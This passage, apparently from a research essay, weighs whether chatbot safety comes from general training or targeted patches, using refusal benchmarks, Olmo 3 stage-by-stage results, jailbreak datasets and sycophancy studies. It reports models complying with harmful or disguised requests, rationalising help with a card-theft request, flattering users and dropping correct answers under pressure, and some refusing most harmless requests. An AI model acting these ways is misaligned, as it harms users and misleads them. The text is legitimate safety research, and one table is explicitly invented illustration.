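Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, so a lack of experience can't explain the gap between them. The gap was similar in the hospital robot test, where the average violation rate was 64.4% for Gemma and 28.0% for Gemini. Google may have put more work into Gemini because it sells it. Gemma models are also small enough to run on modest hardware, and their size probably makes them less safe on this kind of test. Google may also have left some of Gemini's fixes out of Gemma, which would support the patching explanation. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these factors contributed.

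Jiang and colleagues' choice of questions exaggerates the gap in their results. They kept only requests that had drawn a harmful answer from at least one of three small open models. One of the three was an earlier Gemma, so Gemma 3 was tested partly on questions its predecessor had failed. Another was a Llama model, which makes Maverick's result more impressive.

Missing filters could also explain part of the gap. DeepSeek's own filter roughly halved R1's unsafe answers, and the proprietary models in both studies may have had similar filters. But in the hospital test, any filter OpenAI had placed around GPT-3.5 clearly caught very little.

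### Ordinary requests to frozen models

The evidence on ordinary conversation is thin, because none of these studies used a random sample of everyday requests.

In the health-attendant study, the researchers also tested 270 harmless instructions, which they made by rewriting each harmful instruction so that it helped the patient. The 72 models refused 11.9% of these on average, and 44 of them refused fewer than 10%. Proprietary models had no obvious advantage. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%. This is slight evidence against the idea that a model needs later fixes to be useful. But the test counted only refusals, so it would miss other failures such as flattery or invented facts.

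The large gap on harmful instructions may matter little in everyday use. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that models handle those requests as they did in the hospital test. A typical open model would then give a harmful answer to 0.073% of all requests and a typical proprietary one to 0.024%, a difference of about one answer in 2,000. Both models could seem acceptable, even though the open one had received no fixes after release.

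A tester could easily get better evidence from gpt-oss-120b by giving it a random sample of conversations that began after August 2025 and checking how often it fails in ways that OpenAI has fixed in ChatGPT since then. If the frozen model still failed in these ways often, later fixes would account for much of ChatGPT's everyday good behaviour, but if it rarely did, they would probably account for little of it.

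When a model with frozen weights answers well without a filter or safety prompt, the good behavior has to come from something the developer did before release. If Maverick refuses to help with a weapon under these conditions, it does so because of Meta's training, even if other models refuse more often. That training may have included examples aimed at the failures of earlier Llama models, and the finished weights don't show which examples mattered. To find out, a tester needs the developer to also publish the model's intermediate versions and the data used at each stage.

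## Measuring each training stage in fully open models

Most developers of open-weight models publish only the finished model. A few also publish the training data and a copy of the model saved after each stage of training, called a checkpoint. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such family of models, made by the Allen Institute for AI, with versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters. An outsider can test every checkpoint to see what each stage changed and can search the data for fixes.

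### Two tests at every checkpoint

The tester runs two tests, one of harmful requests and one of harmless requests that resemble them, on the pretrained model and again after each later stage: training on example answers, preference training (on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning. If U₀ is the pretrained model's unsafe rate and U₁, U₂ and U₃ are the rates after the later stages, stage k changes the unsafe rate by U_k − U_(k−1). The change in needless refusals is calculated the same way.

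If a safety test leaves out harmless requests, a model that refuses almost everything can look the safest. In Ettinger and colleagues' comparison of larger models, K2-V2 had the highest safety average, 88.5 out of 100. It refused 99.6% of the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests modelled on real jailbreaks, but also about 94% of the harmless ones written in the same style.

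The tester also has to use the same settings for every stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models with their written-out reasoning on and off. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate from 31.7% to 40.8% with no change to the weights.

Latif and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, including the pretrained model, on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The table combines their results with Ettinger and colleagues' WildJailbreak scores for the Instruct version, which answers without reasoning at length first.

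| After | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate | Harmful WildJailbreak requests refused | Harmless ones refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 39.0% | 35.4% | | |
| Example answers | 3.0% | 4.8% | 80.9% | 11.9% |
| Preference training | 5.3% | 8.9% | 72.5% | 3.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% | 69.1% | 2.0% |

Nearly all the improvement in safety came during training on example answers. The later stages made the model more willing to answer, which removed most of the needless refusals but also led it to answer more harmful requests. *Tulu 3* (2024), an earlier open recipe that Olmo builds on, shows the same pattern. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.7 on WildJailbreak after training on example answers, 81.1 after preference training and 78.8 at the end. The 70-billion-parameter model's score fell less, from 88.6 to 86.2.

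This fits Paul Christiano's view that imitation produces most of the good behavior and ratings add little. But the example answers included safety data, so the 36-point drop on SORRY-Bench reflects both the training method and any fixes in that data.

The smaller differences may be noise. The SORRY-Bench rates for the last three stages correspond to 13, 23 and 17 unsafe answers out of 436. When Latif and colleagues reran the example-answers checkpoint with the same settings, its rate was 3.9% instead of 3.0%.

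### What a pretrained model already does

Before this training, Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers to only 39.0% of the SORRY-Bench requests. Some of its other answers were probably refusals, since pretrained models do refuse some harmful requests. But the grader also counts an answer as safe if it rambles or changes the subject, so 61% is an upper limit on refusals. SORRY-Bench's own grading model put the share of requests the pretrained model went along with higher, at 55.4%. A better test would grade refusals, harmless answers and nonsense separately.

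The form of the prompt also affects the score. *OLMo* (2024), the report on the first model in the family, says the pretrained model scored 81.4 on ToxiGen, where lower is safer. The score fell to 14.4 after training on example answers and to 1.7 after preference training. In the version of ToxiGen used for Olmo 3, each prompt lists ten toxic sentences for the model to add to, and pretraining teaches a model to continue text.

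A pretrained model may also have learned to refuse from chatbot answers in recent web text, which DeepSeek and xAI both encountered. The Olmo team also added instruction data and reasoning traces late in pretraining to prepare the model for later stages. So the starting point in the table already includes some assistant training, and perhaps some of other companies' fixes. A model pretrained entirely on text from before ChatGPT would be a cleaner baseline.

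### More reinforcement learning, without a safety category

The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, improved much more during reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues first released it after 750 steps, then continued training on the same data to 2,300 steps. Its safety average rose from 68.8 to 83.6. Its refusal rate rose from 25.6% to 71.7% on harmful WildJailbreak requests, and from 0.3% to 7.7% on harmless ones.

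The training used about 100,000 prompts covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. More of this general training apparently made the model much safer, which is good evidence for the training explanation. The evidence would be weaker if the chat prompts included harmful requests, or if the judge model that scored some of the answers rewarded refusals.

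The Olmo team also applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model, without first training it on example answers. According to Latif and colleagues, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% to 10.3% when the training rewarded following precise instructions. It fell only slightly, to 35.1%, with training on mathematics, and rose to 55.7% with training on general requests. So reinforcement learning can make a model more or less safe depending on what it rewards, though some of the "safe" answers may just have been poor ones.

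### Harmless training and a fifty-example repair

Later training can also undo earlier safety training. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied reasoning models built by training existing chatbots further on harmless subjects such as mathematics and code. The original chatbots gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, another public test. After the extra training, the rate was between 60% and 95%. For one model, s1.1-7B, a thousand science and puzzle examples were enough to cause this increase.

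When Yong and Bach asked the models to classify the same requests, the models still labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. But their reasoning often included an excuse for helping. For example, given a request for a way to steal customers' card details from a shop, a model might assume that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences.

Yong and Bach then repeated s1.1-7B's training from the same original chatbot, adding 50 examples of reasoning about safety. Harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9% on StrongREJECT and from 90.7% to 19.7% on WildJailbreak, with no loss of reasoning ability. The added examples used plain requests, so WildJailbreak's disguised requests can serve as held-out cases. The fix removed 94% of the failures on the first test and 78% on the second, a transfer ratio of 0.83.

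Under the rule for telling patches from recipes, those 50 examples are a patch, and the model was unfit for release without them. But 50 examples can't have taught the model much about harm. They probably worked because the original chatbot had already learned in training to recognise harmful requests and usually refuse them. The fact that so few examples were enough is therefore as much evidence that the earlier training worked as that the patch did, although that training may itself have included patches. Yong and Bach want developers to include such examples whenever they train a reasoning model, which would make the patch part of the recipe.

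Adding more examples of the same kind reduced the remaining failures only slightly. A similar model based on Llama gave harmful answers to 24.6% of the WildJailbreak requests after training with 50 examples, and to 21.4% with the full set of 1,000. Yong and Bach suggest that the training also needs disguised requests, which would mean collecting known attacks. They tested the repaired models on reasoning problems and harmful requests, so these results can't show whether the models began refusing harmless ones.

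Latif and colleagues' own repair had a smaller effect. It used 30 prompts, half of them harmless, and reduced a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model's unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%. A more common training method, using the same reward and 1,000 prompts, left the rate at 15.2%. The two runs differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the method's effect, but it shows that a larger dataset doesn't guarantee a better repair.

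### Where the safety data came from

Ettinger and colleagues list the sources of the example answers for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. About 90,000 of the 2.27 million examples, or 4%, concern safety.

| Source | Examples | Share of safety data | Kind of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 41,100 | 46% | Plain requests, and disguised ones modelled on real jailbreaks |
| WildGuardMix | 38,315 | 43% | Invented attacks and real users' messages |
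| CoCoNot | 10,227 | 11% | Requests that a chatbot should decline for various reasons |

A good part of this data comes from known failures, but the source names don't show exactly how much, because the two largest sources also contain other data. Labels can also be incomplete. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that no source in OLMo 2's preference data has a safety label, yet some of the pairs reuse safety prompts.

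Olmo 3 reused most of this material. It kept Tülu 3's safety prompts and had DeepSeek R1 write the reasoning and answers for the Think models. R1 was easy to jailbreak, which may be one reason the 7-billion-parameter Think model refused only 23.4% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests at a stage when the Instruct version refused 80.9%.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, shows how much the examples based on real jailbreaks contribute. The researchers removed the refusals from a general training set, then added different parts of WildJailbreak while keeping the method the same. With only the plain requests, 57.5% of the attacks in WildJailbreak's own test still worked. That fell to 2.5% with only the disguised requests and 1.7% with the full set. On JailbreakTrigger, a separate test, the full set raised refusals only from 79.8% to 86.8%. The transfer ratio, which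 is the proportional drop in failures on the second test divided by the drop on the first, is about 0.36, so the jailbreak data helped mostly against attacks like those it came from. Without the harmless examples, the model refused 54.4% of harmless requests.

Some patches remove training data, so counting safety examples would miss them. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the developers removed training examples that mentioned a date cutoff after noticing that their models made up knowledge cutoff dates and began answers with "As an AI language model...". Olmo 3's filters remove such mentions by default, so this documented patch has become part of the training recipe.

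Ettinger and colleagues also trained a development version without safety prompts in its preference data, but their results table covers only abilities such as mathematics, coding and chat. Running safety tests on that version would show what the prompts contributed at that stage.

### Varying the method and the data together

The stage-by-stage figures combine the effects of method and data, while the WildJailbreak experiment varied only the data. A factorial experiment varies both by training four assistants from one pretrained model, using each of two methods with and without examples drawn from known failures. One method could use only example answers, and the other could add preference training and reinforcement learning.

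Several choices determine whether the comparison is fair:

- **Amount of data.** General examples should replace the failure-derived ones, so that every model gets the same number.
- **Ordinary safety examples.** All four models should get some. Otherwise the experiment would compare safety training with none at all. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) used a stricter starting point, removing from Olmo 3's example answers everything derived from WildGuardMix and every reply that opened with a refusal.
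- **Who wrote the answers.** The answers shouldn't come from another company's chatbot, because they could bring in inherited fixes.
- **Tuning.** Each method needs its own settings. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), results from training on example answers depended more on the learning rate, the size of each training adjustment, than on extra computing.

The experimenter then measures failure rates on ordinary requests and on held-out ones. These results are invented:

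| | Ordinary, general data | Ordinary, with failure-derived data | Held-out, general data | Held-out, with failure-derived data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple method | 12% | 5% | 30% | 28% |
| Full method | 8% | 2% | 16% | 13% |

For either kind of request, let a and b be the simple method's failure rates without and with the failure-derived data, and c and d the full method's. Then

method effect = ½ [ (c − a) + (d − b) ]

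data effect = ½ [ (b − a) + (d − c) ]

interaction = (d − c) − (b − a)

On ordinary requests, the method effect is ½ [ (8 − 12) + (2 − 5) ] = −3.5 points, and the data effect is ½ [ (5 − 12) + (2 − 8) ] = −6.5 points. They add up to the 10-point improvement because each is averaged over the two possible orders of making the changes. Averaging is a convention for splitting the credit, and an interaction still needs to be reported separately.

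The failure-derived data cut failures by 6 points with the full method (from 8 to 2) and by 7 points with the simple one (from 12 to 5), so the interaction is (2 − 8) − (5 − 12) = +1 point. Proportionally, the data helped more with the full method, cutting failures by 75% instead of 58%. Because the two scales disagree about which method benefited more, the experimenter should again choose the scale in advance.

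On held-out requests, the method effect is −14.5 points, the data effect is −2.5 and the interaction is −1. In this invented case, patching accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement in ordinary use, and the method accounts for about 85% of the improvement on unfamiliar problems. Someone who tested only one kind of request would conclude that one explanation was mostly right.

With 2,000 independent answers per model, the 95% margin of error on ordinary requests is about 1.1 points for each main effect and 2.2 for the interaction. The experiment would easily detect both main effects but could not distinguish a one-point interaction from zero. Halving the interaction's margin would take four times as many answers.

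Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reran a published OLMo 2 recipe with different random seeds, the numbers that fix those chance choices, and found that the resulting models were vulnerable to different jailbreaks. The experimenter should therefore train several models for each of the four combinations, perhaps five of each, for a total of 20.

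### Limits of small open models

Preference training in Olmo 3 Think used no human ratings. For each prompt, a large Qwen model wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller one wrote the rejected answer. The Instruct version added pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. A model trained this way may pick up the judge's biases, but it can't learn to exploit human raters. We can therefore learn little from these stage results about the exploitation of raters, which is the weakness that makes chatbots' good behaviour puzzling. The tests also mostly concern refusals, whereas the most common failures in OpenAI's traffic were forms of dishonesty.

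A small model can also score well on a benchmark's original requests but comply with most of them once they are reworded. On SORRY-Bench's original requests, by the benchmark's own grading, Qwen2.5-1.5B complied with 13.1%, fewer than any of three commercial models (17.0% to 23.2%). Latif and colleagues then reworded the requests in 20 ways. The most effective rewording raised Qwen's rate to 91.5%, compared with 26.1% for GPT-5.5 and 58.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. These figures might suggest that a fix carries over to more new wordings in a more capable model. If so, tests on small models would understate how much patches improve frontier chatbots. But size may not explain the difference, because the commercial models also had more training of every kind and their providers blocked some requests.

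Repeating the factorial experiment at 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters would show whether the effects change with model size. The later training stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about nine days, so a large company could afford 20 such runs. The company could also add real human ratings to test whether exploitable ratings cause any harm that training on the failure-derived data then repairs.

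## A worked case: flattery and excessive agreement

Researchers use the word sycophancy for a chatbot's habit of telling people what they want to hear. It includes flattering users, dropping a correct answer because the user objects, and assuring someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. If the ratings used in training can be exploited, sycophancy is the first failure we should expect, so it is a hard case for the view that chatbots behave well because of how they are trained.

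### How researchers score it

Most tests compare answers to the same request with and without a hint of what the user thinks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, asked chatbots to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. Sometimes the user claimed to like the text and sometimes to dislike it. The score is

S = P(warmer | user likes it) − P(warmer | user dislikes it)

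where "warmer" means more positive than the chatbot's comments when the user gave no opinion. A score of zero means that the user's feelings made no difference.

Another test is to challenge a chatbot's correct answers and count how often it changes them. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, a 2026 critique of one such benchmark, earlier researchers found that asking "are you sure?" reversed an average of 46% of answers across ten models. Some of those reversals are probably due to instability. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) adjusts for erratic changes of answer and reports lower scores for excessive agreement, especially for models with fewer than 8 billion parameters.

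Agreeing with a user is often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore label each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and count only inappropriate agreement, where the chatbot fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting. Because this count doesn't penalise disputing valid claims, a chatbot that disputed every claim would get a perfect score. Testers should include true claims to detect needless disagreement, just as safety tests need harmless requests to detect needless refusals.

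The judge is usually another model, and judges vary in how often they match human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 answers. In *PersistBench* (2026), a sycophancy judge matched human labels on 78% of 50 pass-or-fail decisions, making it too unreliable to compare two models with similar scores.

### Do raters reward agreement?

Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback, and all five were sycophantic. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A user's wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest effect on Llama 2 and the smallest on GPT-4.

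The researchers tested whether ratings were responsible using 15,000 pairs of answers that Anthropic's raters had compared. They had GPT-4 label the answers for 23 features and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

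The reward model behind Claude 2 preferred a persuasive sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic before that stage.

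Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a similarly weak preference for agreement in newer data. In the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values. Much of the preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it.

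However, when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's collection and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters are probably the most similar of the three groups to chatbot users who press a thumbs-up button, so that kind of feedback may be riskier than paid raters' judgements.

Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges that followed written grading rules for 20 values. They chose values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 training steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% when the model was rewarded for these values and 36.9% when it was rewarded for their opposites. The gap was small even though the values were chosen to produce one, but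 it was still growing.

### A shared fault with very different rates

Chatbots are still sycophantic. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a 2026 study in *Science* of 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and several open-weight models. On Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. All 11 were sycophantic to some degree, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*.

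If companies patch different failures at different times, their chatbots should end up with different faults. When every company's chatbot has the same fault, the most likely cause is something the companies have in common. They all use broadly similar training methods, but they also train on much of the same web text and sell to customers who enjoy agreement, so any of these could be the cause.

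The rates differ widely, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models from five developers 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, and the models agreed inappropriately between 0.18% and 47.88% of the time, with the Claude models near the low end. A shared method can't explain that range by itself. Some developers must have used a better version of the method or done something extra, such as training against sycophancy. When journalists asked about the *Science* study, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy, which suggests that targeted fixes account for at least some of the difference.

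### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, after each stage of training. The table averages the results across families. On the opinion test, 50% would be neutral.

| After | Abandons a correct answer under pressure | Agrees with the user's opinion | Social sycophancy in advice |
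|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 67.8% | 71.7% | 47.2% |
| Example answers | 54.9% | 85.4% | 78.3% |
| Preference training | 52.3% | 88.5% | 78.6% |
| Final stage | 52.1% | 92.9% | 78.4% |

Pretrained models already tend to side with the user, and training on example answers makes them much more accommodating when they give advice. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average.

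Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. They identified a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing, and checked that strengthening it generally made the models more sycophantic. They then measured how strongly each dataset activated the pattern. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example answers. The models were also trained on 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference pairs. Still, preferred answers activated the pattern more than rejected ones in every family, so the preference data pushed the models slightly toward agreeing, as expected.

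This doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause. Olmo 3's preference pairs came from models, and commercial chatbots wrote many of the example answers. Those chatbots had gone through preference training, so their answers could have passed on a tendency to agree, much as they can pass on fixes. All three models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Whichever training stage is responsible, a chatbot built with the standard recipe and no specific fixes for sycophancy would probably be sycophantic. The patching explanation predicts this, but it is an exception to the training explanation.

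### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's faulty GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI thinks this feedback probably made the sycophancy worse. In its first statement, the company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

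The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company released the update on the basis of the positive results. Willison thought its biggest mistake was giving those results more weight than the testers' impressions.

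The user trial was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward had trained the model to produce answers people liked.

OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it, but users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI began responding with the prompt edit and rollback described earlier.

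OpenAI then said that problems with personality, reliability or deception could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also planned to offer some updates to volunteers first and to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

The episode fits the patching explanation well. Ordinary changes to training produced the fault, the general tests missed it, and users exposed it within days. The episode also partly supports the training explanation, because the previous version was better balanced and OpenAI attributes that to its main reward signal.

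Users are much less likely to report mild flattery. People in the *Science* study preferred the sycophantic models, and ScienceAlert notes that the behaviour can be too subtle to notice. So this episode may be weak evidence of how well complaints correct mild flattery.

### Have later releases improved?

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports results on fixed prompts of 0.145 for the latest GPT‑4o, 0.052 for GPT-5's fast version and 0.040 for its reasoning version, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, the fast version was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT‑4o for free users and 75% less often for paying ones.

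The score on the fixed prompts fell by 64%, so the transfer ratio from those prompts to real use is about 1.1 to 1.2. But the training conversations resembled real use, so this is a test of close variants. OpenAI also did the grading. The *Science* study is closer to a held-out test, and it still found GPT-5 sycophantic to some degree.

The independent evidence about Anthropic is better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated their test after adding a short profile of the user, like one a chatbot's memory feature might supply. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. It rose by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini but only 0.3 in Claude Opus 4.6, so Claude still behaved well after a change that made some other models much worse.

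The researchers also placed a long conversation before the message. Conversations that revealed a user's personality raised inappropriate agreement by roughly 2 points on average, while equally long ones about science and mathematics lowered it slightly. Because they wrote these conversations in advance, the test can't show whether a chatbot gradually gives in as someone keeps arguing.

*SWAY* (2026) suggests that Claude's advantage depends partly on how users phrase their views. When users stated a view firmly about a Reddit dilemma, three Claude models had sycophancy scores between 0.13 and 0.22, compared with 0.53 to 0.70 for Llama, Mistral and Gemma. When users phrased the view as a firm command, Claude's scores rose to between 0.34 and 0.51, while the others scored 0.49 to 0.64. Some of that rise may just be the models following instructions.

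TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* quotes some ordinary users who find ChatGPT much less flattering and others who think the flattery is just harder to spot. In the magazine's informal test, ChatGPT answered "Broadly, yes" to the claim that social media makes people lonelier, but agreed only "with part of" the opposite claim. A user could easily miss a shift that small in a single conversation.

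### The evidence, test by test

*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) provides some evidence for the transfer test. It retrained only the parts of two small Gemma models most associated with sycophancy, and sycophantic answers became less common on four datasets. But flattery was the hardest to repair of the ten failures that automated researchers worked on in the study described earlier.

*Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* found that, among models with frozen weights, larger ones generally resisted pressure better on medical questions, and Llama 3 models gave in more than Qwen 3 models of similar size. Fixes made after release can't explain that difference.

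In the table, "slight" means a likelihood ratio below about 2 and "moderate" means one between 2 and 5. These are rough judgements.

| Test | Result for sycophancy | Favours | Strength | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | GPT-5 much less sycophantic than GPT‑4o after training against the fault | Patching | Moderate | An absolute rate in real use, graded by outsiders |
| After release | OpenAI withdrew the GPT‑4o update within days, but this only undid its own error | Patching | Slight | Rates before the update, during it and after the rollback |
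| Transfer | Claude holds up well with user profiles, less well with commands; GPT-5 still sycophantic in advice | Neither clearly | | The same model with and without its sycophancy training |
| First releases | Early Claude and Llama assistants gave way easily in 2023; GPT-4 resisted wrong suggestions best | Patching | Slight | A first release that meets the entry rules, compared with a model of similar ability |
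| Frozen weights | Open models sycophantic, with large differences between families | Neither clearly | | A frozen model and a live service from the same developer |
| Training stages | Sycophancy present after pretraining and example answers; later stages rarely remove it | Patching | Moderate | Large models trained on real human ratings |

The rows are not independent, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence. Patching still better explains the improvement in this behaviour. The standard training recipe tends to produce an agreeable chatbot, and the largest documented reduction came after OpenAI trained specifically against sycophancy.

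The main reason for doubt is that Anthropic trains Claude on written principles, and a general commitment to honesty might prevent most sycophancy without any data that targets it. Anthropic could test this by training a version of Claude on the same principles but without sycophancy-specific data or rewards. If that version still agreed inappropriately less than 1% of the time, that would be strong evidence for the training explanation.

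### Why refusals may be different

Raters and users often enjoy flattery, so training a chatbot on their approval encourages it to flatter more than the developer wants. With dangerous requests, developers can tell raters to mark harmful answers down, and the ratings then discourage those answers, as do the example answers used in training. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, training on example answers removed most unsafe responses but also raised social sycophancy from 53% to 84%.

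Developers are also more likely to notice some failures than others. Someone who gets help with a weapon has no reason to complain, so developers have to search for such failures themselves, usually before release. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests for help with malicious requests could already block a launch, but it had no launch test for sycophancy.
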